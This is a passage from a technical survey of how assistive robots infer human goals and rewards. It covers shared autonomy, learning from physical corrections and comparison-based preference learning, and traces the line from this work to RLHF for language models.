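| Cup | 0.25 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Expected gain | | 1 | 0 |

Moving left has an expected gain of 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.35 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0. Moving forward gains 1 whatever the user wants, so the robot can help before it can confidently predict the user's goal. A robot that acted only on the most likely goal would move left, since 1.2 is more than 1, and would move the wrong way 60% of the time. Moving left is better only when the robot's estimated probability that the user wants the canteen exceeds 0.9.

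Under QMDP, the robot never acts to gather information. Each Q<sub>g</sub> assumes that the goal is known from the next step on, so the formula gives no value to finding it out. The robot would never ask "the cup?", even if the penalty for asking were tiny. Javdani and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user steers all the time and so supplies information without being asked, and that constant questions would probably frustrate people. This defence is weaker when the user gives only occasional inputs.

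Averaging over goals also depends on having a roughly correct belief about the user's goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a puzzle game of doors, keys and gems to compare QMDP with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and helps with it. When the best plan for the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable. But in a problem where the goal inferences were inaccurate, QMDP failed, while the random choice sometimes helped by chance.

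### Why the robot's motion is not evidence

Goal inference in legible motion uses a path's starting point and current position. That works if one agent produced the whole path. Under shared autonomy the robot produced part of it, and a robot that ignores this can mistake its own movement toward a guessed goal for evidence that the user wants that goal.

Suppose there are only two objects, A and B, and the robot's belief in A is 0.55. The user lets go of the joystick. The robot drifts towards A until the path is no detour for A and a detour of cost 2 for B. If the robot treats this path as the user's, with β = 1, its belief in A rises to

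0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × exp(−2)) = 0.90,

although the user has done nothing. The robot then heads for A with more conviction, which produces still more false evidence. Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback and avoid it by multiplying together only the probabilities of the user's inputs. The position of the hand still matters, because the same push to the left means different things in different places, but reaching that position does not count in favour of any goal. In their demonstration, the robot moved without user input and its belief stayed the same.

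This still assumes that people steer as they would without help. Some participants in Javdani and colleagues' own study didn't. One let the robot do most of the work and never steered along one axis, because the assistance always moved the right way along it. Aronson and Short (2024) found that participants noticed changes in the assistance and planned how to adapt to them. In a second study, in a public space, they gave people "assistance" that pushed the robot towards the wrong goals, and people still managed to pick up the cup. The model always treats a hard push to the left as evidence about the goal, but a user who adapts to the assistance may only be correcting a robot that has been pulling too far to the right.

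### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues compared their system with blending in a study of ten people, all with some experience of robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. Half of them started with blending. Both systems predicted goals in the same way.

Participants were significantly faster with the new system (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The researchers also expected participants to prefer it, but the average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new system). When asked how much they wanted to use each system, participants gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and the new system 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants recognised that the new system was quicker but felt more in control with blending. One said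 that they had become a little faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

Ten people are too few to establish a preference, and some participants thought they would come to like the new system with more experience. The gap in speed might also have been narrower with a better measure of confidence, because the blending system used the distance-based measure and gave no help at the starting position. The taste for control is more credible because earlier studies had also found it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users had chosen slower, timid help on easy tasks, and Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues had found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred to control an assistive arm manually, even though it took more mental effort.

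If people value control for its own sake, the robot was working with the wrong cost function. It was uncertain only about which object the user wanted, and took everything else as known, including how much the user minded being overridden. Javdani and colleagues suggested changing the cost function to avoid behaviour that users dislike, and learning a separate one for each person, but their model could not do this during a task. A user also could not teach it to keep the arm away from a laptop. Later researchers made that possible by treating a push on the arm as evidence about the reward.

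A 2017 extension applied the same framework to human-robot teams, in which the person works with their own hands and the robot works alongside them. The robot still has to choose a useful action before it knows the person's goal, although it no longer overrides the person's commands.

### Hidden goals outside robotics

The idea of assistance as a POMDP with a hidden goal predates its use with robot arms. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed it in 2007 in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, with office workers and people with dementia in mind. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by two members of that group, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, as related work from outside robotics.

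Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in a longer article with the same title, define a hidden-goal MDP. A person picks a goal, such as a folder on a computer, from a finite list and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant sees everything except the goal. The model also includes the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. This policy does not have to be a good one.

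If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each step consists of the assistant's action followed by the person's next action. The person's behaviour would be part of the transition probabilities, just as the chance of a grip slipping would be. A hidden-goal MDP is a collection of these MDPs, one for each goal, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, even though the user's goal is the only hidden variable and never changes during the task. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so it is not much simpler than a general POMDP. The result holds even if the environment is deterministic, because the person's random choices can make the problem just as hard. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions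 reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

Fern and colleagues therefore studied an easier case, in which the assistant offers a shortcut before each of the person's actions. The person accepts any shortcut that suits their goal and loses nothing by ignoring the others. For each shortcut, the assistant adds up the prior probabilities of the goals that the shortcut would suit and that fit everything seen so far. It then offers the shortcut with the largest total. Each refusal at least halves the total prior probability of the goals that remain possible, so a person with goal *g* refuses at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(*g*)) offers, where P(*g*) is the goal's prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten wrong offers, however long the task.

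That guarantee does not cover a robot arm, because the arm wastes the user's time whenever it moves the wrong way. But the assistants substantially reduced people's effort in tests on two game-like tasks and on finding folders.

The person's policy is fixed in this model, so they cannot act differently to teach the robot. Assistance games make the person a second player. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the robot's belief update then depends on the person's whole policy as well as the action the robot has just seen.

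### Assistance without a list of goals

Javdani's robot needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people steer towards each one, and a model of how the robot moves. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) removed all three requirements by training a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action from the robot's observations and the user's current command. Part of the reward was known in advance, such as a penalty for crashing. The rest came from the user, who might only indicate at the end of an attempt whether it had succeeded. The network has to learn how commands relate to the user's intentions without identifying a goal explicitly.

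The robot then discards every action whose value falls below a threshold and takes the remaining action closest to the user's command. Suppose a user landing a drone steers hard right, and the estimated values are 2 for hard right, 7 for slightly right and 8 for straight down. With a threshold of 6, the drone goes slightly right, even though straight down has a higher value. Reddy and colleagues had the robot defer to the user in this way because people steer by watching what their commands do, so they steer worse when a machine keeps ignoring those commands.

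Twelve people tested the method in the video game Lunar Lander, where it substantially improved their success, and four more flew a real quadrotor in a pilot study. The method replaces much of the designer's work with training. Training usually takes many attempts, so Reddy and colleagues trained the network in simulation first. The user still has to be able to recognise success.

Other researchers gave up inferring what the person wants altogether. *AvE* (2020), short for assistance via empowerment, trains an assistant to increase a person's ability to affect their surroundings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops this into a method for more complex settings. It measures empowerment as the mutual information between the person's action now, *a*, and the state of the world at some later time, *s*<sup>+</sup>. The assistant maximises

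E[ Σ γ<sup>t</sup> · I(*a*<sub>t</sub> ; *s*<sup>+</sup> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) ],

where γ is the discount factor. Imagine somebody in a corridor who tries each of three doors equally often. If all the doors are locked, the choice makes no difference to where they end up, and the mutual information is 0 bits. With one door unlocked it is 0.92 bits, and with all three unlocked it is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. An assistant with this objective unlocks doors without asking where the person is going.

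The method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its proof that empowerment helps people get what they want assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, a long horizon, an environment in which every state is reachable, and goals spread uniformly over the states. The proof gives a lower bound on how well people do on average across those goals, so it doesn't guarantee a benefit to someone with one particular goal. The measure also depends on the choices people make. Somebody who always takes the left door gets a score of zero at that point whether or not the door is locked, so the assistant gains nothing by unlocking it.

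Blending is still used despite many objections to it. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes linear blending as standard in shared control and uses it to teach drone racing in a simulator. A pretrained expert policy supplies the robot's command, and a second policy sets the amount of help separately for each control axis. The main change is that the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly alone, so it sometimes reduces its help and lets them fail. The hidden variable it infers is the learner's skill, and it models more skilled learners as Boltzmann-rational with a higher β. In a study with 33 participants, 40 minutes of this coaching cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

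Researchers' stated reasons for this work have also changed. Javdani and colleagues, whose funders included the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, wanted to make steering a robot less tedious. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* cites alignment researchers' concern that a slightly wrong reward function could have catastrophic results, and proposes empowerment as a way to avoid part of the problem. Wang and colleagues link people's over-reliance on assistance to what AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment. By the mid-2020s, ideas were also passing from alignment research back into work on assistance.

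## Physical corrections as evidence about the reward

In shared autonomy, the person steers the whole time. Other robot arms work on their own while somebody sits nearby, who may touch the arm only when something is going wrong. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet to the table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person pushes the arm down.

Control engineers have usually treated a push like this as a disturbance, which the arm should yield to safely and then recover from. The most common method is impedance control, which Neville Hogan set out in 1985. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path:

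motor command = *K* · (planned position − actual position) + *B* · (planned velocity − actual velocity).

*K* sets the stiffness of the spring and *B* the strength of the damping. With a low *K*, a light push moves the arm, but when the person lets go, the spring pulls it back and the mug returns to its old height. An arm can also respond to contact by stopping, going limp so that the person can guide it, or delaying its plan. None of these responses changes the arm's objective, so the person has to hold the mug down until it reaches the table.

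Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, so the push gives information about what they want. The robot arm's original path was the best one under its own reward function. If someone pushes the arm off that path, the reward function is probably wrong, and the direction of the push suggests how.

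### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues write the task's reward as a weighted sum of features and assume the robot knows the features but not the weights. The person knows the weights and would rather not push, so the full reward also subtracts a penalty for effort. This gives a POMDP much like the one Javdani and colleagues used for joystick steering, except that the hidden variable is a set of continuous weights instead of one object from a short list. The robot treats each push as an observation and again models the person as Boltzmann-rational.

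POMDP solvers were far too slow to use while somebody was leaning on the arm, so the researchers simplified the problem. On top of the QMDP approximation, the robot keeps only the most probable weights instead of a full belief, and it compares whole paths instead of single actions. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Plan the best path under the current weights and follow it with an impedance controller.
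2. When the person pushes, bend the planned path in the direction of the push. Treat the bent path as the one the person intends.
3. Add up each feature along both paths and take the difference.
4. Change each weight by a step size, α, times the difference in its feature.
5. Plan a new path with the new weights, and continue.

Step 2 is needed because a push acts on the arm at a single moment. If only that point of the path moved, the path would have a spike, so the algorithm also spreads the push over the neighbouring points while keeping the start and goal fixed.

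Steps 3 and 4 amount to

new weights = old weights + α · (features of the intended path − features of the planned path).

The update follows from Bayes' rule. The model assumes that an intended path is more probable the higher its reward and the closer it stays to the planned path. The prior over the weights is a bell curve centred on the robot's initial weights, with variance α. If the normalising sum is approximated, the most probable weights are the initial weights plus α times the sum of the feature differences so far. A larger step size α therefore means that the robot is less certain of its initial weights.

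Because the robot keeps a single estimate of the weights, it has no measure of its confidence. One hard push and several gentle ones can leave it with the same weights. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argue that a robot should also track how uncertain its estimate is and use that uncertainty when it learns.

A simpler robot could adopt the bent path without learning anything about the reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which combines the 2017 work with a 2018 follow-up, compared the two approaches in a simulation where the person wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person because each push changed the path only locally. A learned reward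 also applies to things the person has not yet reacted to, so an arm that somebody has pushed away from one obstacle will keep clear of the next.

The simplifications seem to reduce performance only slightly, at least in small problems. In a simulated task with two features, the learning robot's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) was 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.55 for a full QMDP solution.

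### The same rule in web search

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had already proposed this update rule for systems such as search engines, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In coactive learning, the system offers a result and the user improves on it slightly. For example, a user who skips the first search result and clicks on the second and fourth implies that those two belong at the top. The system adds the features of the improved ranking to its weights and subtracts those of the ranking it showed, which is the rule above with a step size of one.

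The user never has to supply the best answer. If each correction closes at least a fraction *a* of the gap between the system's answer and the best one, the average regret after *T* rounds is at most a constant times 1/(*a*√*T*). Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound, and halving *a* doubles it. Corrections that fall short add another term to the bound. To check whether real clicks are good enough, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. The ranking implied by the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. They guessed that the scheme would also suit other applications, including personal robots.

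Joachims and other Cornell researchers then applied coactive learning to robots. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested it on 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks, where a robot might have to keep a knife away from people or avoid carrying something heavy over something fragile. Users could pick a better path from a ranked list on a touch screen. They could also move one point of the path, either on a screen or by repositioning the robot's arm by hand while it was made to feel weightless. The method ranked paths better than an online version of maximum margin planning, which treated every correction as optimal and so accumulated contradictory examples.

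Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would be coactive learning if the intended path were the planned path with one point moved. Their robot changes what it is doing during the current task, whereas Jain and colleagues wanted the robot to do better next time. Bajcsy and colleagues also derived their rule as an approximate solution to a POMDP. The learning rule thus came to HRI from information retrieval, and HRI researchers added a way to apply it to the force of a hand on a moving arm.

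### Unintended learning

An arm with seven joints is awkward to push, so someone who pushes it down to bring the mug closer to the table may also tip the mug. Suppose one feature measures how close the mug is to the table and another measures how far it tilts. The push raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.2, and the step size is 0.5.

| | Closeness to table | Cup tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the feature | 0.6 | 0.2 |
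| Change in the weight, full update | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in the weight, one feature at a time | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the full update, the robot learns to value tilting the mug, so its next plan may spill the coffee. The person then has to push again to correct a mistake that their first push caused. Bajcsy and her co-authors call this unintended learning. In 2018 they proposed assuming that each push is meant to change one feature, and updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

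The rule assumes that a perfect teacher who wanted to change one weight would push the arm exactly as a change in that weight would move it. The robot should therefore look for the weight whose change best matches the push. Finding that weight takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. This shortcut requires features on comparable scales, since otherwise the choice of units would determine which one had changed most. It also fails when the person accidentally changes another feature more than the intended one. If the person in the example had wanted to tilt the mug, the robot would have learned only about the table.

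Losey and colleagues tested the one-feature rule with a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their body by mistake. This person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules performed identically.

### Two studies with a real arm

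In the first user study, ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The arm made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each participant used both the learning robot and an ordinary impedance controller.

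With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time touching the arm, and the task cost was lower (all p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and of the robot as a collaborator from 1.80 to 4.80. They did not find it more predictable. Participants could only guess from the robot's motion that it had revised its weights. One said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

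The gain over impedance control is unsurprising, since an impedance controller cannot learn. Each task also had only one unknown weight, for a feature the researchers had already given the robot. The study is good evidence that the update works on a real arm with real, clumsy pushes, but weaker evidence about people's own preferences, because the researchers chose the goal.

The second study compared the full update with the one-feature rule. Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm that held the cup either too high or both too high and at the wrong angle. The table shows the one-feature rule's results relative to the full update.

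| Measure | One wrong weight | Two wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Table distance on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

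The one-feature rule did worse on table distance when only that needed correcting (p < 0.001), the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is possibly because the weight for the table gets no update whenever the cup's angle changes more than the table distance. Participants thought the one-feature robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but the researchers had told them which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their answers. The rule improved what the robot learned in the harder task, but it did not significantly reduce people's effort in either task.

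### Pushes that make sense only together

Both rules treat successive pushes as independent. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a case where this assumption fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own infers that the person doesn't care about the bag.

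Their method scores the whole series of pushes under each candidate reward. The score adds up how good the path is after each push, with more weight on recent pushes, and subtracts the person's total effort. The robot then compares this score with the best one possible under that reward in the same number of pushes. Under a reward that protects the bag, a squeeze followed by a recovery scores close to the best possible, so the evidence favours that reward. Finding the best series takes a lot of computation, but the robot can do this before the task begins.

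Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to identify the right reward among three candidates. With the new method, it was right 82% of the time. When it treated the corrections as independent, it was right 31% of the time, about the same as random guessing. A method that used only the final path reached 53% and could not learn until the task was over. The new method's advantage depends on the task. In a simulation with a single robot, where people could fix nearly everything, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections.

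### Corrections in words and to larger models

A push shows which way the arm should move, but not why. Someone who moves a cup away from a laptop might want to keep it away from all electronics, or might only need to see the screen. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses typed corrections to change the feature list. If somebody writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations, using the maximum entropy model.

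Twelve people gave this system a series of corrections and watched the results in simulation. They rated it significantly better at understanding their intent than one system that only adds features and another that only removes them. But it relies on the language model's common sense, so it fails when a preference is personal or surprising. It also ignores degree, so "even further away" doesn't change any weight.

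Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have no feature list to edit. To correct one, a person often takes over the controls, and engineers then retrain the model on what the person did. This teaches it which movements to make in that scene, but the model may not apply the reason for them in other scenes.

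*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the reason for a correction. The person takes over from the robot and explains the correction in words. A second model, which handles images and text, proposes a conditional cost function, such as a penalty for tilting a mug that applies only while the robot is putting it down. The system checks this function against the recording, and the model revises it if the cost isn't higher just before the takeover than during the correction. Later, the unchanged robot model suggests several movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

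In a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, this method succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. Retraining on the corrective movements reached 28%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that took the same number of corrections or three times as many. On real robots, average progress through the tasks was 61.0% with this method, compared with 35.1% with the next-best one. The approach builds directly on the earlier research into pushes, and Bahety and colleagues cite both the 2017 and the 2018 papers.

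Other recent work also treats corrections as more than movements to copy. *BEE* (2026) measures how consistent people's corrections are along each dimension of movement, and keeps the robot close to the human only along dimensions where the corrections are consistent. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) found that corrections to a seven-joint arm lay almost entirely along two or three directions, depending on the task. This gives some support for the idea that people fix one or two things at a time. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) pairs each physical correction with a written command, but a fixed rule generates the command from the arm's displacement, so the command adds no information about the person's reasons beyond what was already in the movement.

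*Q-OIL* (2026) raises a problem for all of these methods. In its data, real users stepped in when the robot's progress stalled, and their corrections were often far from optimal. A stalled robot may have the right objective but lack the skill to achieve it, in which case changing its reward would be a mistake.

### What carries over to alignment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published assistance games in 2016, a year before the first paper on physical corrections, so the idea cannot have come from that work. Dragan co-wrote both papers. The 2017 paper does not cite assistance games, but the 2021 article describes them as the most general form of its own problem. Researchers in both fields were developing the same ideas at the same time, partly through Dragan's work.

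The two fields also shared institutions and funders. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research centre at Berkeley, announced the 2017 paper as the work of Dragan, one of its principal investigators. The paper's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, a major supporter of AI safety research, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Li and colleagues received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. People worried about such risks evidently thought this research worth supporting, though the papers themselves give everyday reasons for it, such as spilled coffee and crushed groceries.

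The argument that an intervention reveals something about the objective applies to any machine that a person interrupts, including by switching it off. The update rule is harder to transfer because it relies on a known list of features. The robots in the two user studies had two or three features, chosen so that participants would understand them, and these always included whatever the person wanted to correct. Nobody has such a list for what makes a good answer to an open-ended question. Even in robotics, when a person pushes the robot to correct something missing from the list, the update still changes the weights of the listed features. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid assuming known features and combine corrections with other kinds of evidence, including people's choices between robot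 motions.

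## Comparisons, from robot trajectories to language models

Few people could show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which was better. Comparisons only require the person to recognise good behaviour, while demonstrations and pushes require some skill at moving the robot. Comparisons therefore suit tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the coordinated movement of a swarm of small robots.

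People could instead score each attempt, but scores tend to drift. Somebody might give a decent attempt seven out of ten and, an hour later, give a better one only six because they have come to expect more. A comparison puts both attempts side by side, but it provides at most one bit of information.

### A formula from statistics

The usual model of comparisons comes from statistics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used a similar model in 1929 to rank chess players. Each option has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other. With rewards as the scores,

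P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better one, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1.

A program learns rewards from recorded choices by searching for the rewards that make those choices most probable. The standard penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the program predicts a 73% chance of A, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can't show whether either option is good. For example, if both trajectories spill the coffee, the person can only say which one is less bad.

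### Approval, rankings and ratings

Researchers trained agents on people's judgments before comparisons became the usual method. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, let people train a program by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict this signal for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, whereas reinforcement learning would also add up future approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it.

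Trainers also react late. In one test, Mountain Car, a simulated weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER therefore spread the credit for each of the trainer's keypresses evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before it. An action that fell entirely within that period received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

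Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines. An earlier program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but showed no progress in their first hundred games. TAMER learned much faster but reached a far lower peak. At least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program.

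Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag turned to rankings because the designer of a robot swarm knows what the robots should achieve together, but not what reward each one should receive, and cannot demonstrate the behaviour. In their 2011 method, preference-based policy learning, a robot shows a new behaviour and an expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert values and picks another behaviour to try. The method represents each trajectory by the share of time spent in various combinations of sensor and motor readings, so nobody has to design features by hand.

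*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the robot's next attempt more carefully to reduce the number of rankings. Many utility functions usually fit the expert's answers so far. Ideally, a possible attempt's score would be the average, across these functions, of the higher of its utility and that of the current best attempt. APRIL approximates this average and favours attempts with a high score. In simulations of Mountain Car and a cancer treatment, with a program in place of the expert, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) after about 15 rankings. IRL needed fewer rounds, but it started with an expert demonstration.

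Comparing whole attempts can be tedious, so Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare short clips instead. Fern and Tadepalli had also worked on assistants for users with hidden goals. Their program with Wilson keeps a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind. It can find a question by drawing two policies from this distribution and looking for a situation in which they would behave differently. A slower method picks the candidate question whose answer is expected to change the distribution most.

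In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two other tasks, balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, choosing the questions barely helped. The expert was again a program, which answered according to the model the learner assumed, so these results don't show how well the method works with real people.

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, objected that rankings waste information. Psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge a single quality, compared with one bit for a comparison. Their robot therefore asked for numerical ratings and allowed for noise in them. It asked for a rating only when its uncertainty about the reward was large relative to that noise. They tested the method on a real robot arm learning to grasp,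 and used the reward learned for a box to teach the arm to pick up a pestle.

Much of this research came from machine learning groups, and only the grasping experiments used a physical robot. The stated motives were practical. Knox and Stone, whose funders included the National Science Foundation and DARPA, wanted to avoid costly trial and error, such as a self-driving car learning by hitting barriers. Akrour and colleagues, with European and French funding, wanted to program robot swarms.

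### Choosing the most informative question

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into HRI for tasks such as driving. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the program keeps a distribution over the weights, which it updates each time a person chooses between two trajectories. It generates both trajectories from scratch, within the limits of the car's dynamics, and picks the pair expected to rule out the largest volume of candidate weights.

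Suppose 1,000 candidate rewards remain, all equally likely, and the person's answers contain no errors. If trajectory A scores higher under 900 candidates and B scores higher under the other 100, the person will probably choose A, which removes 100 candidates. The expected number removed is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 180. A question that splits the candidates evenly removes 500 whatever the answer, and ten questions that each halve the remaining candidates would leave about one. Real answers are noisy, so the program lowers the weight of candidates that are inconsistent with an answer instead of deleting them.

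This rule has a flaw under the Bradley-Terry model. If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate reward predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the formula counts half the volume as removed even though the answer provides no information. Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh and others pointed this out in 2019 and proposed maximising the expected information gain instead, which also tends to produce questions that are easier to answer.

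In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues' method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories. The researchers then asked each participant ten questions and had them rate the driving produced by the weights learned from their answers, slightly altered weights and heavily altered ones. Participants preferred the learned weights, but these were very similar for most of them. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) attributes this similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator. The study is therefore evidence that comparisons can find driving that people like, but not that they can capture one person's taste.

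Composing each question took a lot of computation. Bıyık and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) deals with this by generating several questions at a time. But the questions that are best individually may all ask nearly the same thing. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 questions per task, in batches of ten. About 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving in the simulator. Random questions did poorly because many were redundant. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), combines demonstrations with comparisons and recommends starting with demonstrations, then refining the result with comparisons.

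The 2018 paper acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which also funded some of the research on physical corrections. By then, people worried about catastrophic risk were supporting some robotics research on preferences, although that research was still about driving.

### Scaling up with neural networks

Weeks before Sadigh and colleagues presented their paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted the one that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, are open about how much they took from earlier work:

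| Part of the method | Earlier work they credit |
|---|---|
| Learning what a person values from comparisons, then optimising it | Akrour and colleagues |
| Asking about short clips | Wilson and colleagues |
| Choosing questions by the model's uncertainty | Daniel and colleagues |
| Turning rewards into choice probabilities | Bradley and Terry |

They also cite TAMER as a system that learned a reward function in much simpler settings. They do not cite Sadigh and colleagues' paper, so HRI's best-known work on comparisons was a parallel development and not a source. They suggest that their method could count as a special case of assistance games in which the human may only state preferences.

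Their main addition was scale. Akrour and colleagues could assume a reward that was linear in a set of features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, so the reward could depend directly on the images in a video game. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
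2. The program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward network to fit all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the predicted rewards added up over each clip.

Under the formula, people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference in reward is large. But people sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. The predicted chance of choosing the better clip then never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. They also trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers. The agent maximised the average of the three predictions, and the program selected the clips on which the networks disagreed most for people to compare.

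In the main experiments, the agent never saw the true reward, which the researchers used only to measure its success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, people's answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as answers from a program that knew the true reward. On one task, people's answers worked better, apparently because the instructions asked them to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn.

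Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents improved substantially on most games, but one trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by a standard method on the true score. Each result with human answers came from a single run, so differences between games may be partly luck.

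The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one researcher's time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Labelling for an Atari agent cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost $25, so the researchers saw diminishing returns from further reducing the number of comparisons.

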